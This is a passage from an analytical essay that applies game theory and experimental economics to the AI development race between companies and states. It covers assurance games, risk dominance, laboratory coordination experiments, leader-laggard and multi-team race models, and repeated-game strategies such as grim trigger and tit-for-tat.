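The argument continues to higher estimates until the required confidence drops to 50%, at an estimate of about 18%. So at 15%, both developers may be certain that they are in an assurance game, and certain that the other knows it, and still race. They race because each worries that the other worries, and so on through some number of steps, that somebody's estimate is below 10%. Making the errors smaller adds steps but doesn't change where the argument stops.

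The full theorem says that both developers hold back above 18%. The argument for this depends on there being some developers so worried that they would hold back even if their rival raced. Ikaxas's basic model has no such developers unless disaster is certain, so both could still race at 20% or 30%. In that model, private doubt can lead developers to race but can't guarantee that they hold back. If the loser's AI can also cause a disaster, some developers would hold back whatever their rival did, and the argument can then show both when developers race and when they hold back.

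The kind of doubt also matters. In a second version of the hunt, van Damme and Carlsson give each hunter a small, independent chance of finding an unusually tempting hare. The doubt doesn't spread, because a hunter can't infer from what he sees what another has seen. If A thinks there is a 5% chance that B's leaders have a private reason to race, A is still 95% sure of B, and joint restraint survives as long as p* is below 95%. An AI race is likely to involve both kinds of doubt. Estimates of the danger rest largely on shared evidence, so doubts about them can spread in the way the theorem describes, whereas doubts about a particular leader's ambition may not.

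### Coordination failure in the laboratory

Few people reason through that many steps, so it takes experiments to find out whether players race because they lack confidence in their rivals. *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) reports an early and much-cited set of experiments in which students in groups of 14 to 16 each chose an effort from 1 to 7 without communicating. Each student's pay depended on their own effort and on the lowest effort in the group, which the experimenters announced after every round.

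*An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) describes an experiment in which each student earned $1.30 for a round if everyone chose 7. A student who chose 1 earned 70 cents whatever the others did, and one who chose 7 earned 10 cents if anyone else chose 1. No student could earn more by choosing a lower number when everyone else chose 7, so students had reason to go lower only out of fear that someone else would, not out of greed.

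The students' first choices varied widely, but within ten rounds 72% of them were choosing the lowest effort. The experimenters then made effort free, so that choosing 7 carried no risk. Immediately 84% chose 7, and by the fifth round 96% did, which suggests that the students understood the game. When the experimenters brought back the original payoffs, 84% of the students were choosing the lowest effort within five rounds. Their recent success together did not give them enough confidence to keep choosing 7 once it was risky again.

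Pairs did much better with the same payoffs. When the same two students played each other repeatedly, 90% reached the highest effort within seven rounds, although Crawford notes that these students seemed to be trying to influence their partner's later choices. When partners changed every round, effort varied without a clear trend. The gap between large groups and pairs is partly explained by how confident a player must be. Suppose a student expects everyone else to choose either 7 or 1. Choosing 7 is then better than choosing 1 only if the chance that nobody else chooses 1 is above 50%. A student in a pair therefore needs to be more than 50% sure of one person, while a student in a group of 15 needs to be about 95% sure of each of the other 14, if they choose independently.

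Later experiments with two players varied the payoffs to see whether restraint follows the required confidence. Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, had 70 Brown University undergraduates play 16 stag hunts at a time for 15 rounds, with a new partner each round. Joint restraint always paid 90 points and a joint race 60, while the payoffs for racing alone (T) and holding back alone (S) differed from game to game. The students earned money for one randomly chosen game, at $35 per 100 points. Seven of the games show the range of results:

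| T | S | p* | Held back in round 1 | Held back in round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40 | 24% | 84% | 97% |
| 45 | 30 | 40% | 74% | 80% |
| 25 | 10 | 43% | 63% | 57% |
| 65 | 40 | 44% | 73% | 84% |
| 65 | 20 | 62% | 47% | 20% |
| 85 | 40 | 80% | 60% | 50% |
| 85 | 10 | 91% | 40% | 9% |

Behavior in the games diverged as students gained experience. By the last round, a majority held back in seven of the eight games in which holding back was risk-dominant, and in none of the other eight. But p* explains only part of the variation. Two games in the table require nearly the same confidence, 43% and 44%, yet 57% of students held back in the first and 84% in the second. The loss from holding back alone was 50 points in the first and 20 in the second, so students may have reacted to the size of that loss as well as to the odds, though not every pair of games fits this explanation. Results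 also depended on chance and on what had happened earlier. In the 43% game, the share holding back rose above 90% in one session and fell below 20% in another.

Risk aversion doesn't seem to be responsible. Another 70 students played for lottery tickets instead of points worth a fixed sum, which is meant to make people indifferent to risk, and by the last round they chose no differently from those playing for points. The setting mattered more. When Dal Bó and colleagues had other students play just one game per round, restraint was more common, and it reached high levels even in a game with a p* of 62%. In data they collected from eight earlier experiments with 970 participants, some sessions reached perfect restraint in games where racing was risk-dominant, while in other such games nobody was holding back by the eighth round.

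### From students to states and companies

In a laboratory the experimenter sets the payoffs, whereas when a state races, an observer can always suspect that it secretly preferred to win. The students in the large groups could not gain by choosing a low effort when everyone else chose 7, yet most of them ended up choosing the lowest effort. So fear alone can produce a race that nobody wants. The same students held back far more often in games that required less confidence, which supports the claim that measures that lower p* make restraint more likely.

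The percentages in the table don't carry over to governments. They don't show that a government that needs to be 44% sure of its rival has a 57% or an 84% chance of holding back. Students played differently when the number of games on the screen changed, and the differences between a student and a government are much larger. The students knew the exact payoffs, while nobody knows q. They faced anonymous strangers and could not talk, but governments and companies have intelligence about their rivals and can negotiate. A state that loses a race to superintelligence may get no second attempt, whereas a student who held back alone lost some points in one round and then got a new partner.

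Multiplying every payoff by a million leaves p* unchanged, so in theory the size of the stakes should make no difference. But a person who would risk 90 cents to win 10 cents on a stranger's cooperation might refuse van Damme and Carlsson's version of the bet. If the students in the 43% game held back less because the loss was larger, decision-makers facing an enormous loss may want more confidence in their rival than the formula requires before holding back themselves. They would also have more reason to find out what their rival intends, and an experiment that forbids communication can't measure how much that would help.

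Groups of people also differ in how they play. Marginal Revolution's *Is it harder for high-caste men to coordinate?* (2014) reports an experiment by Benjamin Brooks, Karla Hoff and Priyanka Pandey in which men in India played a stag hunt repeatedly. High-caste men settled on the better equilibrium significantly less often than low-caste men. After trying to cooperate with a partner who did not, high-caste men were 29 percentage points less likely than low-caste men to keep trying. The payoffs were the same for both groups, so an analyst who knew only p* would have predicted no difference.

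## Unequal rivals and more than two of them

The required confidence p* was easy to calculate because the two rivals had the same payoffs. In reality there are more than two developers, some are ahead of others, and they fear disaster to different degrees. A developer that is ahead has less to gain from taking risks than one that is behind, so the same race can have assurance payoffs for the leader and prisoner's dilemma payoffs for the laggard. Each additional rival is also one more that could break a pause.

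### A leader and a laggard

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Edward Roussel and colleagues model two states that each hold back or race to build superintelligence. The payoffs depend on four quantities:

- The capability gap is how far the leader is ahead, counting computing power, research progress and wealth. It is 0 when the states are level.
- The winner's advantage, V, runs from 0 to 1. A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 1−V if its rival does, so when V is 1 the loser gets nothing.
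- The cost of lost control, C, is how bad a catastrophe is. Both states get −C, whichever of them caused it, and C can be larger than 1.
- The uncertainty, σ, is how much luck matters. When σ is small, a slight lead almost guarantees victory.

A state that holds back runs no risk of catastrophe. One that races and finishes first causes a catastrophe with probability 15%, but racing also shifts the capability gap by 0.15 in its favour. If the states are level and σ is 0.1, racing against a restrained rival raises a state's chance of finishing first from 50% to 82%. When both hold back, one still finishes first, but safely. The "moratorium" therefore resembles the slower pace in the RAND model more than a complete stop, so fear of losing again favours racing even against a restrained rival.

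The 15% is a judgement, not a figure calculated from survey results. The median answer in the 2023 survey of machine learning researchers was 5%, but Roussel and colleagues point out that between 38% and 51% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of disaster, and that respondents to an older survey put the chance of bad or extremely bad outcomes at 31%. None of these figures is an estimate for a state that races.

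Each state has two thresholds for C, one for each thing its rival might do. Write ℓ for the chance that the state finishes second if both make the same choice. Holding back is the better reply to a rival that holds back when

C > (V/0.15)(1 − e^(−0.15/σ))ℓ − 1,

and the better reply to a rival that races when

C > (0.85V/0.15)(e^(0.15/σ) − 1)ℓ − 1.

Both thresholds rise with ℓ, so the laggard's are higher than the leader's. A state that is likely to lose anyway has more to gain from the boost and is less likely to be the one that causes the catastrophe. With V = 1 and σ = 0.1, the thresholds are:

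| Capability gap | Leader, if laggard holds back | Leader, if laggard races | Laggard, if leader holds back | Laggard, if leader races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 8.9 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 4.3 | 2.8 | 13.4 |
| 0.2 | Below 0 | 1.4 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

A state has prisoner's dilemma payoffs if C is below both of its thresholds, assurance payoffs if C is between them, and harmony payoffs if C is above both. Combining the two states gives four cases.

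**Both race.** Level rivals both race when C is 1, and rivals with a gap of 0.1 both race when C is 2. In the second case, the leader would hold back if the laggard did, but the laggard races whatever the leader does, so the leader races too.

When C is 5 and the rivals are level, both need assurance, because each will hold back only if it is confident enough that the other will too.

**Both hold back** when the rivals are level and C is 10, and also when C is 5 and the gap is 0.2. In the second case, the leader holds back whatever the laggard does. The laggard would race if the leader did, but since the leader doesn't, the laggard holds back too.

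**The leader holds back while the laggard races.** With a gap of 0.2 and a C of 2.5, restraint lowers the leader's chance of winning from 88% to 62%. The leader accepts this because only the laggard is then taking risks, which lowers the chance of catastrophe from 15% to about 6%.

The range of C in which both rivals need assurance shrinks quickly as the gap between them widens. It runs from 1.6 to 8.9 when the rivals are level and from 2.8 to 4.3 when the gap is 0.1, and it disappears once the gap passes about 0.13. So in this model, building trust matters most between rivals that are nearly level. When one is well ahead, the outcome depends mainly on whether the laggard's own payoffs favour restraint.

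Under Roussel and colleagues' formulas, racing is the only equilibrium up to a C of 1.6 between level rivals and up to 2.8 when the gap is 0.1, so a laggard close enough to overtake by cutting corners is harder to restrain than an equal. This differs slightly from their statement that the case in which both rivals race is most prominent near parity.

A smaller prize or more luck makes restraint easier. Between level rivals, reducing V to 0.7 lowers the two thresholds to about 0.8 and 5.9, and raising σ to 0.2 instead lowers them to about 0.8 and 2.2. In the formulas one state or the other always wins, so σ measures luck in which one does, although the paper describes it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. The lower threshold also depends on the assumed 15%. Between level rivals, it is 1.6 at 15%, 2.9 at 5% and 0.6 at 30%.

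Roussel and colleagues argue that C is rising, citing open letters, opinion polls and the AI safety summits governments have held since 2023. This evidence shows growing concern, but the thresholds depend on how bad leaders think a catastrophe would be compared with losing, which it doesn't measure.

### How many teams there are, and what they know

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presented the first formal model of an AI race. Any number of teams compete, and each chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, there is a disaster and every team gets 0. If it does, the winner gets 1 and each other team gets 1−e, where e is the enmity between teams, so at full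 enmity (e = 1) a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Chance gives each team a capability between 0 and some maximum. Suppose the maximum is 2, so that differences in skill can be up to twice as large as anything a team gains by abandoning safety. At full enmity, the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
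| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams makes a disaster more likely here because each team has a smaller chance of winning, and so less to lose by taking risks that matter only if it wins. But if teams know only their own capability, and capability matters enough, extra teams can make the race safer, because it becomes more likely that one of them is strong enough to win without taking risks.

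Knowledge of capabilities adds to the danger because some teams learn that cutting corners will help them. A team that discovers a rival just behind it knows that a little extra speed would make a difference, which it couldn't tell without that information. When everyone's capability is public, the leading team's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. The leading team therefore takes almost no precautions when its lead is tiny and is more careful when its lead is large.

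In that model the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to a race between two states, using the contest formula that Roussel and colleagues later adopted. Their measure of decisiveness, m, is the same as 1/σ. They found that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only in very decisive races. In their main example, the switch comes at an m of 6, where a state that gives up 0.15 of safety against an equal rival raises its chance of winning from 50% to 71%. When luck matters more than that, close rivals gain less by cutting corners. Openness then makes the race safer overall, because states that are far apart learn that they need not compete so hard.

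The missile race of the 1950s illustrates the danger of secrecy. Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built quickly, and when it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Inspections to count the Soviet missiles would have removed much of the reason to hurry.

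Emery-Xu and colleagues also let the loser's safety level affect the chance of disaster, and found that both states then took fewer precautions. This seems to contradict the earlier result that a second dangerous AI gives a worried player more reason to hold back, but that result assumed that a second racer adds new danger. In this model, the overall risk is a weighted average of the two states' risks, so a careless rival's risk replaces part of the winner's rather than adding to it. Each state controls less of the outcome, and part of the benefit of its own care goes to its rival.

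*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines competition between firms rather than states. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety, and as the number of firms grows, the industry moves resources from safety to speed. Beyond a critical number, firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has negative expected value for them. A firm that dropped out would still suffer any catastrophe the others caused, so, as Dziuda explained in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

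These firms could be in a prisoner's dilemma rather than an assurance game, even though each would be better off if nobody built AGI. The negative expected value applies to a crowded race, so it shows that P (the payoff when they all race) is low but leaves open how high T (the payoff from racing while the others hold back) is. Below the critical number, achieving AGI has positive expected value, and a firm that raced alone would have no competitor forcing it to skimp on safety. It might well gain by racing while the others held back, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

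The model also complicates the case for limiting computing power. Extra resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that the effect of those resources on the danger reverses at the critical number of firms. Below that number, extra resources can make the race safer because firms spend some of them on safety.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models how extra competitors affect an AI race. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. With two labs, each spends 11%. With three, each spends 50%, and with four or five, each spends 95%, the most the model allows. The chance of catastrophe rises from 53% to 75% and then 81%. A new lab increases the pressure to race because each lab now bears a smaller share of the danger its own speed creates and has one more rival to take the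 prize from. The levels are illustrative, since Gan assumed the 75%, following a scenario from the AI Futures Project, and adjusted the strength of competition so that three labs would spend 50%. The differences between two, three and four labs come from the model, although they depend on those assumptions.

### One racer among many

In most of these models, all the players have the same preferences. When one player in Ikaxas's two-player model put the chance of disaster at 5% and the other put it at 20%, the first drew the second into a race. A single racer can also draw in a larger group. Suppose six developers have the same payoffs as before, and five put the chance of disaster at 20% while the sixth puts it at 5%.

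The sixth developer races, which leads the other five to race even though they wanted a pause. The first of the five to join gets −1.8 by racing, compared with −2.6 by staying out. Even the last to join gets about −2.3 by racing, which is still better than −2.6. The developer that started the race also ends up below 0, even on its own optimistic estimate, so it too would have accepted a binding agreement.

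The incentive to join the race weakens as more developers enter, because each racer's chance of winning shrinks. The second developer would stay out only if joining raised the chance of disaster by more than about 9 percentage points, while for the last developer about 3 points would be enough. A single racer is therefore less likely to draw in all the others if each careless project adds its own danger.

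An arms race can start even when neither player is a committed racer. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) studies two players who almost certainly prefer that neither acquires new weapons, but who each have a small chance of being a type that arms whatever the other does. An earlier version of the paper shows that an arms race can then be the only equilibrium, however small that chance is. Baliga and Sjöström call the mechanism a multiplier effect. A player with only a slight preference for restraint will arm because the other might be a committed racer. That makes arming more likely overall, so a player with a somewhat stronger preference for restraint will arm too, and so on. The independent doubts in the hunting example did not spread this way because no hunter was close to indifferent. If committed racers are rare enough, talking beforehand can help.

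Small doubts about each rival add up when there are many rivals, as in the large laboratory groups. Suppose one racer is enough to spoil a pause, and each rival independently holds back with probability 0.95. The probability that all of them hold back is about 0.77 with five rivals (0.95⁵), 0.60 with ten, and 0.36 with twenty.

In the RAND example, a country had to be 80% sure that its rival would hold back. Suppose it instead faces five rivals that decide independently, and the same payoffs apply whenever at least one of them races. If the country is 95% sure of each rival, it is only 77% sure that all five will hold back, so it races. It would need to be about 96% sure of each. In the LessWrong example with a 20% chance of disaster, the required confidence is only 44%, so being 85% sure of each rival is enough.

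These figures assume that the rivals decide independently. If all five would follow the same government order, or react in the same way to the same evidence of danger, the chance that all of them hold back could be as high as 95%. The same government or evidence could also lead all five to race at once, but since one racer can spoil a pause, five racing would do it no more damage than one.

In *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), simulated developers copy whichever conduct has had the highest payoff. If unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast as safe development and the prize is close, developers would all do better if everyone were safe once the risk of a setback passes 33%, yet unsafe conduct keeps spreading until the risk reaches 78%. Based on the payoffs, the game within this range is a prisoner's dilemma up to a risk of about 67%, and above that an assurance game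 in which racing is risk-dominant.

Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, modelled similar developers in networks where a few compete with many others and most compete with only a few. Unsafe conduct became much less common, and they suggest that regulators could influence a whole industry through a small number of well-connected developers. This may apply to the wider market for AI products, but it is less likely to apply to a handful of leading companies that all compete with one another, because networks where every developer had the same number of connections brought little or no improvement.

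### A smaller group with a joint lead

A racer that keeps going spoils a pause only if it can reach the dangerous technology before the others resume. Suppose three developers are 12, 11 and 10 months ahead of the best outsider. The first can pause alone for only a month before the second catches up. If all three pause together, the outsider needs 10 months to catch the third. A group whose members trust each other can therefore pause without the rest, provided the pause it needs is shorter than its lead over them.

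The formula for the leading team's safety in *Racing to the Precipice* supports this. At full enmity, a team with a capability of 1.8 chooses a safety level of only 0.1 if the next team is at 1.7. If the top teams merge, or bind themselves to act as one, and the best outsider is at 1.0, the lead is 0.8, and so is the safety level. But a group that uses its whole lead for a pause ends up level with the outsider, in the kind of close race where the model predicts the fewest precautions, so it has to keep part of the lead for finishing safely. And if the safety research it needs takes 18 months, a group with a 10-month lead still depends on the outsider's restraint.

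A lead measured in months can also be misleading. If an outsider advances partly by copying the leaders, it will slow down when they stop, so the group has more time than its lead suggests. But an outsider that steals a leader's latest model can erase the lead immediately. A group of American companies would have to judge how much time it has before Chinese developers catch up, as well as smaller American ones.

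The leaders might instead give the laggard a reason to hold back. *The IAEA Solution*, an analysis published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact needs no outside enforcement. But when the rewards of being ahead are high, it prevents a race only if the gap between the two sides is of certain sizes.

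The group cannot make such a bargain with everyone who might use an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download. A developer that releases a strong model gives every other outsider the same starting point, including many that could not have trained it themselves. This shortens the group's lead and adds possible racers, and the developer cannot take the model back if it later decides to join the pause.

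Complete openness would have the opposite effect in Gan's model. If every lab published all its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would slow to the pace they would choose jointly. Real releases are delayed, leave some research private and reach foreign rivals. Gan lists all three as departures from the ideal. When trailing developers publish and the leaders do not, the leaders still have a prize to compete for and have less time to pause.

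## How repeated play turns a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game

In most of the models so far, each player chooses once and its rival cannot respond. But AI developers choose again with every system they train, and a developer that races today may lead its rival to race tomorrow. If the players care enough about later rounds, a game that is a prisoner's dilemma in each round can become an assurance game over the whole series.

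### Adding up the rounds

Suppose two players face a prisoner's dilemma with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. After each round, they play another with the same payoffs with probability δ. The expected number of further rounds is δ/(1−δ), so at δ = 0.8 they can expect four more.

Each player chooses a strategy, meaning a plan for the whole series. One strategy is to always race. Another is grim trigger, which means holding back until the rival races and then racing for good. The expected totals are:

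- If both use grim trigger, neither ever races, and each gets R/(1−δ).
- If both always race, each gets P/(1−δ).
- A player that always races against grim trigger gets T in the first round and P in every later one, which adds up to T + δP/(1−δ).
- Its grim-trigger rival gets S in the first round and P in every later one, or S + δP/(1−δ).

These totals are the payoffs of a new game, in which each player chooses once between the two strategies.

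| δ | Always race against grim trigger (T) | Both use grim trigger (R) | Both always race (P) | Grim trigger against always race (S) | Game | p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.7 | 5 | 1.7 | 0.7 | Prisoner's dilemma | None |
| 0.55 | 6.2 | 6.7 | 2.2 | 1.2 | Assurance game | 69% |
| 0.6 | 6.5 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | Assurance game | 50% |
| 0.8 | 9 | 15 | 5 | 4 | Assurance game | 14% |

Grim trigger is at least as good a reply to grim trigger as always racing when R/(1−δ) is at least T + δP/(1−δ). In terms of the one-round payoffs, that simplifies to

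δ ≥ (T−R)/(T−P).

Here the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. A player that breaks joint restraint gains 2 (T−R) in that round and loses 2 (R−P) in each later round. When δ is 0.5, play continues for one more round on average, so the expected loss equals the gain.

Always racing remains the best reply to a rival that always races, however high δ is, because a grim-trigger player loses P−S in the first round before it responds. But it loses nothing after that. The loss is 1 in every row of the table, while the gain from joint restraint grows with the number of rounds the players can expect. The required confidence is therefore

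p* = (P−S) / ((P−S) + (R−P)δ/(1−δ) − (T−R)).

Grim trigger is risk-dominant when δ is above 0.6. When δ is between 0.5 and 0.6, the game is an assurance game in which always racing is risk-dominant.

The table includes only two strategies, which is a drastic simplification. A player in a five-round prisoner's dilemma has more than two billion, according to the textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games*. But the table would be the same if the players used tit-for-tat, which means holding back in the first round and then copying the rival's previous move.

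The assumption that every round has the same payoffs matters more. If all the payoffs grew by a fifth each round, a δ of 0.5 would have the same effect as a δ of 0.6, because the later rounds would count for more. But a developer that races while its rival holds back may gain a lasting lead. The rival then loses more than one round's payoff by trusting it, so p* falls more slowly than in the table.

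Repetition also doesn't remove the temptation to race in each round. A player that could race once without being found out would still do so. It holds back only because its rival can respond, so secrecy, or a belief that the race is nearly over, can turn the assurance game back into a prisoner's dilemma.

### The shadow of the future

In *The Stag Hunt*, Skyrms traces this argument to Thomas Hobbes and David Hume. Hobbes imagined a "Foole" who thinks it reasonable to break agreements when doing so benefits him. Hobbes answered that other people would let such a man into their society only by mistake, so the Foole was ignoring his own future. Hume wrote that he would help someone he felt no kindness towards because he expected help in return. Both relied on the shadow of the future, the weight that later rounds have in today's decision.

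Skyrms uses payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1 and a δ of 0.6. Two grim-trigger players get 7.5 each, and a player that always races against grim trigger gets 7. Two players that always race get 5 each, and a grim-trigger player that meets a constant racer gets 4. The repeated game is therefore a stag hunt, in which grim trigger is the better choice only if the other player is more than 67% likely to play it too (p* = 67%). Skyrms concludes that the shadow of the future has not solved the prisoner's dilemma but "transformed it into the problem of cooperation in the Stag Hunt".

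### What the folk theorem leaves open

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, a survey of experiments, explain a more general result about repeated games, the folk theorem, under which sufficiently patient players can sustain a very wide range of outcomes in equilibrium. They can sustain any average payoffs that they can generate together and that give each player at least what it could secure alone. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player can secure 1 per round by always racing, so the possible outcomes include an average of 3 each, an average of 1 each, and much in between.

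Some of these equilibria are lopsided. Suppose A races in every other round while B always holds back, and each will race forever if the other breaks the pattern. A averages 4 per round and B averages 1.5. B still does better than in a permanent race, and the arrangement is an equilibrium once δ exceeds about 0.84. A leading developer might demand terms like these while its rival insists on equal ones. *Most Prisoner's Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems*, a LessWrong post, warns that players who back incompatible demands with grim triggers can end up racing forever. Even if each developer correctly believes that the other wants restraint, they still have to agree on which pattern of restraint to follow.

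The theorem also depends on there always being some chance of another round. If both players know that round 10 is the last, nobody can respond to what happens in it, so both race. Neither then has anything to protect in round 9, so they race in that round too, and the same reasoning leads back to round 1. A race that one side can win outright may have such a last round. Real players do not reason so strictly, and some hold back at the start. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that how often they do so depends strongly on the details of the game. But Dal Bó and Fréchette report that restraint drops close to zero in the final round. In Dal Bó's experiments in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, people held back significantly more often in games with a random ending than in games with a known length, even when both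 kinds lasted equally long on average.

Players also need to see what their rivals did, because they can't respond to racing they don't know about. Less reliable information doesn't necessarily rule out restraint, but it changes which strategies work well.

### Why possible restraint often fails to appear

The condition on δ shows only that restraint can be an equilibrium. In experiments, players who can sustain restraint do not always do so, contrary to what economists have commonly assumed.

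Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, had 266 New York University undergraduates play between 23 and 77 repeated games each. A computer decided at random after every round whether the game continued, and paired the students afresh after every game. T was always 50 points, P was 25 and S was 12. R and δ differed between sessions:

| δ | R | δ needed for restraint to be an equilibrium | p* | Held back in first rounds |
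|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 | 0.72 | None | 10% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 0.40 | 72% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 48 | 0.08 | 38% | 39% |
| 0.75 | 32 | 0.72 | 81% | 26% |
| 0.75 | 40 | 0.40 | 27% | 61% |
| 0.75 | 48 | 0.08 | 16% | 85% |

Restraint was an equilibrium in five of the six games, but a majority of students held back in only two. They generally held back more when p* was lower, except that they held back more at a p* of 81% than at 72%.

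The differences between the games grew as students gained experience. Where restraint could not be an equilibrium, the share of students who began by holding back fell from 29% in the early games to 5.5% after about 110 rounds. Where it was an equilibrium but not risk-dominant, the share fell from 31% to 22%. Where it was risk-dominant, the share rose from 47% to 71%, although in three of those nine sessions restraint was less common in the last game than in the first. Students were more likely to hold back if their previous partner had begun that way, so early luck may have helped some groups and hurt others.

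The survey by Dal Bó and Fréchette pools data from 15 papers with 2,415 participants and finds the same pattern. In their seventh game, 49% of participants began by holding back when restraint could be an equilibrium, and 14% did when it could not. Risk dominance separated the games slightly better, with 56% holding back when restraint was risk-dominant and 16% when it was not. But risk dominance did not guarantee restraint. Two of the games had a δ of 0.875 and met the condition for risk dominance, yet 86% of participants held back in one and only about a third in the other, where the loss from holding back alone was much larger.

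This loss does not appear in the condition δ ≥ (T−R)/(T−P), because a player that is certain its rival will hold back has no reason to worry about S. In *Equilibrium Selection in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo (2011) derived a stricter threshold for δ that does depend on S, and found that it predicted behavior better. For the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, this threshold is 0.6, the δ at which grim trigger becomes risk-dominant. One of their games, converted to the same scale, had the same T, R and P but an S of −15. Its δ of 0.75 was well above the ordinary threshold of 0.5, but p* was 80%, and very few participants held back.

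In *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty*, Boczoń, Vespa and colleagues (2025) tested whether p* predicts what players do. They use the term "basin of attraction" for the range of beliefs from 0 to p*, in which always racing is the better choice. In an earlier version of the paper, Vespa, Weidman and Wilson (2021) reanalysed the later games that 996 participants played in previous experiments. Restraint was consistently rare when p* was above 50%, and became more common as p* fell below that.

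They then ran new experiments with groups of two, four or ten, all with a δ of 0.75. Each player got $20 per round if everyone held back and $11 if everyone raced. The gain from racing alone and the loss from holding back while anyone else raced were both $9 in some groups and $1 in others. If the others decide independently, a player in a pair with $9 at stake has to be 33% sure that its partner will hold back, and a player in a group of four with $1 at stake has to be 33% sure of each of the other three. As predicted, sustained restraint was about equally common in both. Groups of four with $9 at stake and groups of ten with $1 at stake both require 69%, and sustained restraint was less common in these groups but again similar between the two. First-round choices fitted the predictions less well. The results suggest that lowering the stakes of a single round can make up for having more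 rivals.

Allowing players to talk had a larger effect than any of these changes. In a game where participants held back less than 1% of the time after the first round, the chance to exchange messages beforehand raised the figure to 80%. But when Vespa and colleagues lowered δ until restraint was only just an equilibrium, talking no longer led to lasting restraint. Messages can give players confidence in each other, but that is little use to players who would gain almost as much by racing. (Andres (2024), in *Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication*, proposes a separate threshold for δ when players can talk.)

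The participants' restraint seems to have been mostly strategic. In an experiment by Ernesto Reuben and Sigrid Suetens that Dal Bó and Fréchette describe, players could make their choice depend on whether the current round was the last. They held back less often when it was, and very few held back in a last round even when they knew the other player was holding back. Players in a prisoner's dilemma behave this way when nobody can respond to their choice.

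A government in an AI race will not get dozens of practice games, and the students' first games were much less orderly than their later ones. With R at 40, 54% of students held back in the first round of their first game when δ was 0.5, but only 37% did when it was 0.75. For one typical set of payoffs, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that raising δ from about 0.1 to 0.9 increases the share of people who hold back by 13 percentage points in their first game and by 61 points in their fifteenth. A high δ is therefore weak evidence that a government will hold back the first time.

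### When players misread each other

Under grim trigger, a single mistake ends joint restraint for good. A developer might build a data centre to serve ordinary customers, and its rival might mistake it for a secret training project. Suppose that δ is 0.9 and that each round of joint restraint carries a 10% chance of a false report, seen by both players, that one of them raced. Two grim-trigger players then have only a 35% chance of getting through ten rounds without a false report, and the expected total for each falls from 30 to 20.5.

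Tit-for-tat is more forgiving than grim trigger, but one mistake can set off retaliation that lasts many rounds. If B wrongly believes that A raced, B races in the next round and A copies it in the round after that. The two then take turns racing, and each averages 2.5 per round instead of 3. A second mistake can leave both racing. Tit-for-tat is also a weaker deterrent. A player can race once, hold back while its rival retaliates, and then return to joint restraint. It gets 5 and then 0 instead of 3 and 3, so racing once is worthwhile whenever δ is below two thirds, even if neither player ever misreads the other.

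Players could instead respond to an apparent race by racing for a fixed number of rounds. In the example with false reports, one round is too short to deter deliberate racing, because a player would expect 28.9 if it raced and accepted the punishment, and 28.3 if it held back. Two rounds are enough. The table compares this strategy with grim trigger, for a player that would get 10 if both players always raced.

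| Response to an apparent race | Total if both players use it | Total against a rival that always races | p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race for good | 20.5 | 9 | 13% |
| Race for two rounds, then hold back | 27.1 | 6.3 | 61% |

Forgiveness recovers most of the payoff that two grim-trigger players lose to false reports. But if a player forgives on a fixed schedule, a committed racer can exploit it in every third round, so before adopting this strategy the player must be much surer that its rival will hold back. If the rival had some way to show that it was ready to hold back too, the player could limit the damage by waiting for that evidence.

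*Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) finds a similar limit on forgiveness. In its model, players follow a sequence of choices and restart it whenever their choices differ. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and very patient players, any stable sequence that leads to restraint must begin with at least two rounds in which both players race. With fewer, a player could gain by exploiting its partner and then restarting.

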